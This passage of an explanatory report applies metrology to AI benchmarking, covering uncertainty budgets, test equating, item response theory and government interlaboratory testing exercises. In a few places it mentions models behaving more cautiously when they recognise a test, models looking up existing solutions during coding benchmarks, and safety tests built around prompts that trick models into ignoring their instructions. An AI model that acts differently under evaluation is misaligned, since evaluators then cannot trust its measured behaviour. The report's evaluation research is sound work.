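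Hardness laboratories face the same choice. They check a machine indirectly by testing a reference block, and directly by measuring its parts, such as the force it applies and its depth gauge. When a machine gives the wrong number for a block, Low advises a direct check to find the cause and warns against "blind adjustments". To make a direct check, an AI laboratory would compare its copy of the weights, prompts, tools, time limits and grader with those named in the certificate.

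In this example, the laboratory finds that its harness cuts off long answers. The fault cost the frozen model 25 correct answers, or 2.5 points. Other models lose more or less, depending on how long their answers are:

| Model | Score without the fault | Score with the fault | Score after adding 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference model | 70.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Model A, short answers | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
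| Model B, long answers | 85.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

Model B is five points better than Model A, but the laboratory would put it one point behind. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't resolve this disagreement.

Even a result of exactly 70.0 would not have proved that the harness was sound. If the grader had also accepted 25 wrong answers, the two faults would have cancelled out for the frozen model. Faults also cancel out in hardness machines. Low reports that some manufacturers thought most American machines would fail a full direct check because technicians had adjusted one part to make up for an error in another. Such a machine can pass on the reference blocks and then give wrong readings for steel of a different hardness or for another metal.

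After repairing the harness, the laboratory runs the frozen model again. If the model now scores 69.6, the remaining gap is well within the uncertainty and needs no correction. A correction is more defensible if a steady gap remains after every part has passed its check. For hardness machines, Low suggests measuring the gap at three levels and fitting a line, so that the correction can differ between soft and hard steel. An AI laboratory would likewise need at least a weak, a middling and a strong frozen model, and would have to include the uncertainty of the correction in its results. It should also review the scores it has issued since its last successful check, because the fault in the harness may have affected them.

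### Putting successive benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators have to replace a benchmark once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Scores on the new benchmark aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the new questions are usually harder. Exam boards have the same problem when one year's paper is harder than the last. They use test equating, a statistical method for matching scores on one paper to equivalent scores on another. To do this, they may give both papers to the same students or include some of the same questions in both. In AI evaluation, models take the place of the students.

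If every model scored ten points lower on the new benchmark, evaluators could just add ten. More often the new benchmark also stretches or compresses the differences between models. Costa tests for this with the equation

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

where g is a way of expressing the score, such as its logarithm, α is a constant shift and β is the stretch. If β is 1, a shift is enough.

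Costa's audit covers 62 models and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. One example is from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. METR revised its test from version 1.0 to 1.1, and seven models have results on both. The estimated slope (β) relating new results to old ones on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a doubling of task length on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, and a sixteenfold increase corresponds to a factor of about 28. Anyone who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change in the test for faster progress.

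The other example compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. Here β depends on how the scores are expressed. It is 1.31 for percentages, 1.98 for their logarithms, and 0.98 for logits, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as large as a rise from 90% to 95% in percentage points, but just over half as large in logits. We cannot tell from the data which version is right, because the differences have no physical meaning to check against. The logit value is also weak evidence that a shift is enough, because its confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 models for this pair and 31 for METR's, if the scatter stayed the same.

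Equating assumes that both tests measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of the method. Equating also assumes that the models that took both tests are typical of other models and ran under comparable conditions each time. Leaked questions can also distort the result. If several of these models had memorised answers to the old test, the new test would look harder than it is.

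To make the links more reliable, Costa recommends anchor panels, which are sets of models or questions chosen in advance to cover the range of scores and run on both versions. A panel of models works only while the old models remain available. In the audit, 26 closed models have METR results, but none of the 35 open models does. Costa selected the models and does not claim the list is complete. Still, METR's link depends on models that their developers can withdraw, and running some open models on both versions would let others repeat the exercise.

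### NIST's platform for sealed tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that runs models on data their developers cannot see. According to NIST's road map of 24 July 2026, data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test. NIST plans to publish the scores with their uncertainties on a leaderboard, and hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

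AITE began with three tests and results from one model. In all three tests, the model receives text and an image and responds in text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on reviewing variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. Each test has its own measure of error.

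The platform allows reliable comparisons among the models it tests, because they all face the same unseen data and scoring. Other laboratories cannot use it to calibrate their own scores, because they cannot rerun the tests. The overview identifies its one model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source release from autumn 2025, so nobody can use that model to check a harness. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says its results do not endorse any product. The initial tests also leave out dangerous abilities such as hacking. NIST could come closer to a Rockwell block by naming an open model and certifying its score on a dataset that laboratories can obtain, but the road map does not include this.

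### Whether there is a quantity to trace

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that reference standards and better tests need a theory of measurement. Perrier describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". If one group reports that its model is more robust, but uses a metric that nobody has validated, other groups cannot compare their results with it. Engineers' mathematical tools for risk also require quantities whose properties are known, such as whether a ten-point difference means the same at every level. Perrier therefore wants researchers to establish what relations hold between systems before they assign numbers. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

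But "capability" may have no such order. One model may be better at writing code and another at legal analysis, and which is more capable overall depends on how much weight each task gets. Costa observes that a record can hold many scores without measuring "one stable quantity". After reviewing 56 further sources, Costa found no single number that could replace the existing measures. That doesn't prove that no such number exists, but it's a reason not to wait for one. Perrier accepts part of this, and thinks it would be useful to show rigorously that some properties of AI are hard or impossible to measure.

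Hardness testing works without defining hardness as a single general quantity. The American standard that Low describes has 30 Rockwell scales, which use different forces and tips, and no general method converts accurately between them. Engineers still rely on Rockwell C because it helps them estimate properties such as strength and resistance to wear. AI evaluators could likewise trace a score on version 1.2 of a set of intrusion tasks, run with a named harness, without agreeing on what capability is. The score would support claims about other abilities only as far as it predicts them. Those predictions would be harder to rely on than the link between hardness and wear, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark.

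## Calculating the uncertainty of a benchmark score

In the frozen-model example, the certified score and the laboratory's own score each had an uncertainty. Metrologists have had an agreed procedure for calculating these uncertainties since 1993, and most of it applies to AI tests.

### The procedure

The current introduction to the procedure is JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), usually called the GUM. A laboratory calculates an uncertainty in five steps:

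1. Write a measurement model, an equation that connects the result to everything that affects it.
2. List the sources of error in an uncertainty budget. JCGM warns against omitting any that matter, because an omission can break a traceability chain or lead to a wrong decision about whether a product meets its specification.
3. Estimate each source as a standard uncertainty, which corresponds to one standard deviation. A Type A estimate comes from statistical analysis of repeated observations. A Type B estimate comes from other information, such as a calibration certificate or expert judgement.
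4. Combine the estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
5. Multiply the result by a coverage factor to get a range that probably contains the true value. According to the metrology website isobudgets, in *What is a coverage factor (k)*, the factor is typically between 2 and 3. A factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence if the errors follow a bell curve.

The formula for the fourth step is

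u = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …)

where each numbered u is a standard uncertainty and each c is the change in the result when that input changes by one unit. Squaring allows for the fact that independent errors partly cancel. Errors that tend to occur together need extra terms.

*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example with three sources of uncertainty. The calibration is accurate to ±0.03 at two standard deviations, so its standard uncertainty is 0.015. The instrument's resolution is ±0.005, and the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, so the standard uncertainty is 0.005 divided by √3, or 0.0029. Repeated readings have a standard deviation of 0.010. If every sensitivity coefficient c is 1, the combined standard uncertainty is 0.018. It would still be 0.018 without the resolution term, so paying for a better display would barely reduce the uncertainty.

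### A budget for a score of 80%

Suppose a model scores 80% on 198 questions, the number in GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The measurand is the model's accuracy on questions of this kind, averaged over reasonable ways of wording the prompt. A simple measurement model is

observed score = true accuracy + question effect + prompt effect + grader effect + serving effect

The serving effect comes from the hardware and software that run the model. All terms are in percentage points, so every c is 1.

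The question effect arises because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. For a score p on n independent questions, with one answer to each, its standard uncertainty is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. The other three figures in the budget are assumptions for illustration, which a laboratory would have to replace with its own measurements.

| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square | Share of the total |
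|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.8 | 8.1 | 57% |
| Prompt wording (assumed) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 28% |
| Grader (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Serving setup (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Combined | 3.8 | 14.1 | |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 80% ± 7.5 points. (The unrounded combined figure is 3.75.)

The extra sources of uncertainty can change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised more safeguards for any model whose true accuracy exceeds 85%. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true accuracy exceeds 85% is about 9%. A developer who counted only the uncertainty from the choice of questions would estimate 4%.

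Because the formula squares each component, the largest ones dominate the total. The next table shows the effect of several improvements. In the row with four prompts, the prompts' effects are assumed to be independent, so averaging over them halves the prompt component.

| Change | Combined (points) | At a coverage factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Perfect grader | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Average over four prompts | 3.3 | 6.7 |
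| Twice as many questions | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Four prompts and twice as many questions | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Adding questions reduces the uncertainty most, but experts would have to write and check 198 new graduate-level questions. Adding three prompts reduces it nearly as much and needs only computing time, so a laboratory on a small budget would probably start there. A perfect grader would be hard to build and would make little difference.

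The measurand determines which prompts to include. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a method from educational testing for estimating how well a score generalizes to other conditions. The paper treats a paraphrase that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument rather than another wording of the same prompt. If the measurand specified one exact prompt, the uncertainty budget would have no prompt component, and the score would apply only to that prompt.

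### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of questions adds to a benchmark score's uncertainty only if the score is supposed to apply to other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Evaluators often report the two as one quantity.

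The two need different error bars because an answer can vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In the worked example, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose that 0.10 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.06 from differences between attempts. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the 0.06 contributes to the uncertainty. Repeating each question reduces that part of the uncertainty but not the variance that comes from differences between questions.

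| Standard uncertainty in points | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Generalized accuracy | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark, though more attempts per question can narrow the interval. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

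Generalized accuracy is the relevant quantity for most decisions. A developer worried about network attacks, for example, also cares about networks that aren't in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions: a driving theory test whose questions are all public, and a set of important unsolved problems that people want solved for their own sake.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form,

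log(p/(1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 2 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0.6 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The GLMM is "mixed" because it estimates each ability separately but treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a similar model for yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and reports no significant difference between four language models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This doesn't prove that the five are equally good, because a study of that size can miss a small difference.

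Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading models with three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same generalized accuracies as simple averages, with the narrowest intervals of the methods compared. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different things may be hard for people and models, or the labels may have been poor.

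The best way to make a benchmark score more precise depends on where the variation comes from. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the table problems, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate should therefore write more table problems, but rerunning the same questions could help more on the fallacies. Keller and colleagues also separated these two sources of variation to compare languages on Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test.

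The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but it is difficult to check that the questions are a fair sample of a larger set. People wrote the GPQA questions and then selected the hard ones, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all graduate science questions, so "similar questions" can only mean questions that the same process would produce.

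HiBayES, a related method from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates the uncertainty at each level of nested results, such as repeated attempts at questions within subjects.

### Item response theory with few models

Item response theory (IRT), which exam boards use to analyse tests, adds one more number to each question:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 for every question, the equation is the same as the simple GLMM. The equation is useful mainly because it makes evaluation cheaper by helping evaluators choose fewer questions. A question gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly, so evaluators can leave out questions that nearly every model passes or fails. *Item Response Theory for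 AI Safety* (2026) uses this to build shorter versions of eight safety benchmarks that together contain 5,255 questions.

Exam boards usually have many more candidates than AI evaluators have models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response theory (IRT) still works with few models, many questions and abilities that cluster together. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks, with three versions of IRT and four estimation tools. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Simulation let the researchers compare every estimate with its true value. But they generated the answers from IRT equations, which real models may not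 follow, so IRT could do worse in practice.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) applies item response theory (IRT) to 15 language models, far fewer than the recommended minimum of 200 test-takers it cites. The version of IRT with a discrimination parameter had not converged after 333 iterations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. A simpler version without that parameter converged and preserved the ranking of the models.

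The critique matters for AI 800-3 because 22 models is also a small number. It should affect the difficulty estimates for individual questions most, since each estimate depends on answers from only those 22 models. The estimate of a single model's accuracy is more reliable because it depends on that model's answers to every question.

### Measured sizes of the components

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated runs covered here. It ran three coding models ten times in each of several setups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. The best and worst of ten runs with the same model and setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Small differences early in an attempt led to different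 strategies.

In one setup, the average score was 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. For that score, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger because it also includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A laboratory that reported only the spread of its runs would therefore report less than half the uncertainty.

Using only a few runs also gives a poor estimate of the spread. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on a coding test, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.6 to 2.7. Half of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Wang recommends calculating the variation within each question and then averaging across questions, which uses far more of the data than comparing total scores.

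*ReasonBENCH* (2025) appears to contradict these findings, because it attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance to repeated runs. That figure probably covers only differences in overall performance between runs. Random changes in single answers mostly cancel within a run and would fall into the quarter of the variance that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

Prompt effects differ greatly between models. Anthropic reported a five-point shift from relabelling answer options. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1.4 points, so the assumed 2 points is plausible. But 2 points would be far too small for the open models whose accuracy moved by up to 76 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) shows how to separate question difficulty, prompt wording and run-to-run noise, but treats its figure for prompts as an upper limit because it may include other effects.

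For AI graders, the main concern is a grader that favours one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions does not reduce this error, because the grader has the same preference on every question. The error can be reduced only by adding graders. If this source alone contributed a standard uncertainty of 1 point, the smallest difference that one grader could detect between two models would be 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8 points, even with a million questions.

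Computing infrastructure matters most when models run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous setup than with the strictest, which stopped a program as soon as it exceeded its allowance. Increasing resources to as much as three times the specified amount reduced crashes but didn't clearly change the score. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks that it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages. The extra memory had changed the test, so averaging scores from the different setups would mix two measurands.

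Within the moderate range, scores differed by just under 2 points. Dividing half of that by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.6. The same calculation for the full six-point range gives 1.7. The assumed 1 point lies between these values, though it is probably high for a test like GPQA-Diamond, where the model only has to answer questions. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

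### Comparing two models on the same questions

A comparison between two models that answer the same questions can be more precise than either model's score. Suppose Model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and Model B answers 144, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. If the models had taken different tests, the uncertainty in that difference from the questions alone would be 8.5 points at a coverage factor of 2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

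But if they took the same test, an unusually hard set of questions would have lowered both scores. Only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose A alone was right on 23, and B alone on 9. The uncertainty of the difference is then 5.6 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be chance. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions.

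Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the uncertainty of such a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Having the models answer each question repeatedly reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding enough repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and results may differ for safety tests.

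When two models are compared, the effects of the prompt, grader and serving setup also cancel to the extent that they change both scores equally. A confusing prompt that lowers every model's score by a similar amount has little effect on the comparison, but a prompt written for Model A still gives that model an advantage.

### Common errors

Confidence intervals that account only for sampling error can become less reliable as evaluators collect more data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they left out the uncertainty from the choice of AI grader and prompt wording.

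The worked budget has the same problem. An interval based only on the choice of questions would contain the true accuracy about 86% of the time with 198 questions, 50% with 2,000 and 18% with 20,000, because the interval shrinks as questions are added while the other three components still add up to 2.4 points. Messing also found that dividing a fixed number of model calls better among the sources of error roughly halved the error on MMLU.

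Other mistakes are easier to correct:

- Some evaluators report only the spread between runs. Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for this, since repeating the same tasks cannot show how a model would do on others.
- Run-to-run noise can enter the budget twice. With one answer per question, √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes it.
- A margin of ±2 points at 95% confidence is a standard uncertainty of 1. Entering it as 2 quadruples its weight in the sum of squares.
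- Adding the four components directly gives 6.8 points instead of 3.8, as if every error were at its worst in the same direction.
- Questions about the same passage or program are not independent. If the 198 questions formed 66 groups of three, and the model always got all or none of a group right, the question component would be 4.9 points.

### What a budget cannot include

An uncertainty budget describes how far a result may be from the measurand, but it cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual after blocking sources where models could look up existing solutions, such as the project's history and the open internet. The score fell by 9.1 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and 7.5 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, but by less than one point for the older Opus 4.6. Cursor promotes a competing benchmark, although the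 result also made its own model look worse. More runs of the original test would have narrowed the interval, but the score would still have mixed programming with looking up answers. Costa warns against assuming that a narrow interval covers errors in the test itself.

A model that recognises a test and behaves more cautiously than it would with customers causes a similar problem. The shift affects every run, so the runs may agree closely and the calculated uncertainty may be small. JCGM allows estimates based on judgement, but the test results give an evaluator no basis for entering ten points for this effect rather than two or forty. An entry of ±10 would also imply that the model might be safer than it looked, when the concern is that it is more dangerous. The evaluator can instead state, next to the uncertainty, the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside the test, and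 look for evidence of that in records of actual use.

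## Comparing laboratories that test the same model

A laboratory's uncertainty budget can include only the sources of error that the laboratory knows about. In the frozen-model example, the laboratory didn't know that its harness cut off long answers, so its budget left this out. A second laboratory that tests the same model may get a different score, which gives both a reason to look for the cause. Metrologists organise such tests as interlaboratory comparisons. Government institutes have run three joint exercises on AI models since 2024, but only some parts of them were interlaboratory comparisons.

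### How to design a comparison

A comparison usually has five steps:

1. A coordinator gives every laboratory the same item. For AI this means the same model weights and the same questions, with the exact versions recorded.
2. The coordinator writes a protocol, which fixes everything that defines the measurand.
3. Each laboratory runs the test several times, with its own staff and equipment.
4. Each laboratory submits its scores, uncertainties and logs before it sees anyone else's. Otherwise, a laboratory with an unusual result may search for mistakes until its score matches the others, while those with typical results never check theirs.
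5. The coordinator analyses the results, and only then do the laboratories discuss the causes of any differences. Corrected results appear next to the original ones.

The second step is the hardest for AI. If the protocol specifies every prompt, setting and line of code, the comparison tests little more than the laboratories' hardware. If it specifies only the questions, scores will differ mainly because the laboratories wrote different prompts. The coordinator should fix the prompts to test whether laboratories can follow a method, or vary them deliberately to measure how much the choice of prompt matters.

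Toxicologists have used comparisons between laboratories to make nanoparticle test results more consistent. If the coordinator also sets a pass mark for the laboratories, the comparison becomes a proficiency test.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and the E_n score

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people use the same method and equipment on identical items within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when the method and items are the same but the laboratories, people and equipment differ. The standard treats each result as a sum:

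result = overall average + laboratory effect + run-to-run error

If s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratory effects and s_r that of the run-to-run errors, the reproducibility standard deviation s_R is

s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²)

Suppose several laboratories test a frozen model, with an s_r of 0.8 points and an s_L of 1.5. Then s_R is 1.7. Two runs in the same laboratory should differ by more than 2.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.8) only about one time in 20. For single runs in two different laboratories, the limit is 4.7 points. Anyone who compares scores from two institutes needs the between-laboratory limit, but the studies of repeated runs in the previous section, such as the one by Bjarnason and colleagues, can supply only the limit for a single laboratory.

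The E_n score tests whether two particular results agree, given the uncertainties that the laboratories state:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually with a coverage factor of 2. One result often comes from a reference laboratory. An E_n above 1 or below −1 indicates that the results disagree. The laboratory that scored 67.5 ± 0.9 on a model certified at 70.0 ± 0.8 has an E_n of 2.1, ignoring the sign. After the repair, it scored 69.6, which gives an E_n of 0.3.

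A low E_n does not prove that a laboratory is accurate. If the same laboratory had reported 67.5 ± 5, its E_n would have been only 0.5 despite the fault. A coordinator therefore has to check whether the stated uncertainties are reasonable and small enough for the decision at hand.

### The pilot with Llama-3.1 405B

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024, shortly before the first meeting of what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in late 2025. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model, so they accepted benchmarks that were probably saturated. Singapore AISI's *A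 Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, first 89.9 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

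GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's responses together, and traced the differences to the limits on response length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points, or about 83 problems if Singapore used the whole standard test set of 1,319. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

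SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall. The standard deviation between the institutes was 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated errors of 0.3 and 0.4. Anyone who used those errors to predict another institute's score would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

However, the 4.7 points do not measure reproducibility as ISO 5725 defines it, because the institutes deliberately used different prompts. They also cannot measure the effect of the prompts alone, because each institute used only one. Singapore's 4.2-point lead over the UK might come from its four examples or from some other difference in its setup. If each institute had run all three prompts, the nine scores would have helped to separate these effects. Three laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread reliably. Even if laboratories'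 scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 points.

### Calculating E_n for the pilot

Singapore gave no error for its scores, so E_n can be calculated only for the UK and the US. The result depends on what "±" means, which the institutes did not define. It could be a standard uncertainty, which has to be doubled before it goes into the formula, or an expanded uncertainty, which can be used as it is.

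| Benchmark | Difference (points) | E_n if "±" is standard | E_n if "±" is expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 |

On SQuAD2.0, the two institutes' results disagree under either reading. On GSM8K, the first reading puts them almost exactly at the limit, so rounding in the published figures could determine whether they agree.

The first reading is more likely. The errors seem to describe how much the scores might change with a different set of questions. For a benchmark of 1,319 problems, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.6 points for the UK score and 0.5 for the US score, the same as the stated errors. It also comes close to the stated errors for SQuAD2.0, if the institutes used that benchmark's 11,873 development questions.

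But both institutes used the same questions, so much of this error cancels in the difference. The E_n formula assumes independent errors, so it understates the disagreement. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the E_n for GSM8K would be 1.4 rather than 1.02. The UK and US institutes probably still disagreed after the debugging, by a net total of about 21 problems. Comparing their logs problem by problem would be more informative than any summary score, because it would identify the responses that the institutes marked differently.

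The pilot also lacked blind submission. The technical teams met every week during the work, which helped them find Singapore's fault quickly. But a gap of six points attracts more attention than a gap of one, and a fault that affected all three institutes would have produced no gap.

### The second exercise and ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. An AI grader judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the institutes then judged the responses in their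 own languages.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These parallel runs come closest to an interlaboratory comparison. The main results come from a single run by Singapore in each language, after a few repeat runs had looked consistent.

The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest for Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Often the model began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, human graders found 81 unacceptable. The AI grader caught 41 of these and missed 40, though it raised no false alarms. Such a grader could help find bad responses, but a safety score based on it alone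 would be too high.

The human graders were not a reliable reference either. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. A French and an English grader reached different verdicts on two similar responses because only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on. The same prompt could also test different things in different countries. One prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense as a copyright test in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Laboratories would have to agree on whose law applies before anyone could compare their results on this test.

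### The third exercise and AI agents

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026.

Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time two AI graders judged the agents' actions. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, one disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases on average (15% to 36%, depending on the language) and the other in about 28% (23% to 41%). Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

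These rates are much higher than in the second exercise, probably in large part because an agent's long series of actions is harder to judge than one answer. But the procedure had also changed. In the second exercise, human graders could see the AI grader's verdict and which model had produced the response. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information, and in the third exercise Singapore moved the AI verdicts to a separate sheet. If seeing the verdicts influenced the human graders, the earlier figures understated the disagreement.

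For the hacking tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and Intercode, which has 79. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but hardly at all over the next five. Many individual results were still unstable. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in only some attempts, and the other model did so on 39.

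Some settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Removing one tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect. A higher temperature, which makes responses more random, lowered the success rate of only one model. (Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary says it was the other model.) The unaffected model's settings also excluded unlikely words, which may have prevented a similar drop. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore have left the two models running under different conditions.

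Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. UK AISI notes that the faults did not necessarily cause these failures, because the models could still have solved the tasks another way. But the faults may have lowered the success rates, which would make the models seem less capable of hacking, and so less dangerous, than they are. UK AISI suggests that evaluators consider leaving out tasks on which such faults repeatedly cause failure. Laboratories comparing results would have to agree on a rule for leaving out tasks before seeing the scores, because otherwise each could drop different ones.

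### Comparison or divided labour

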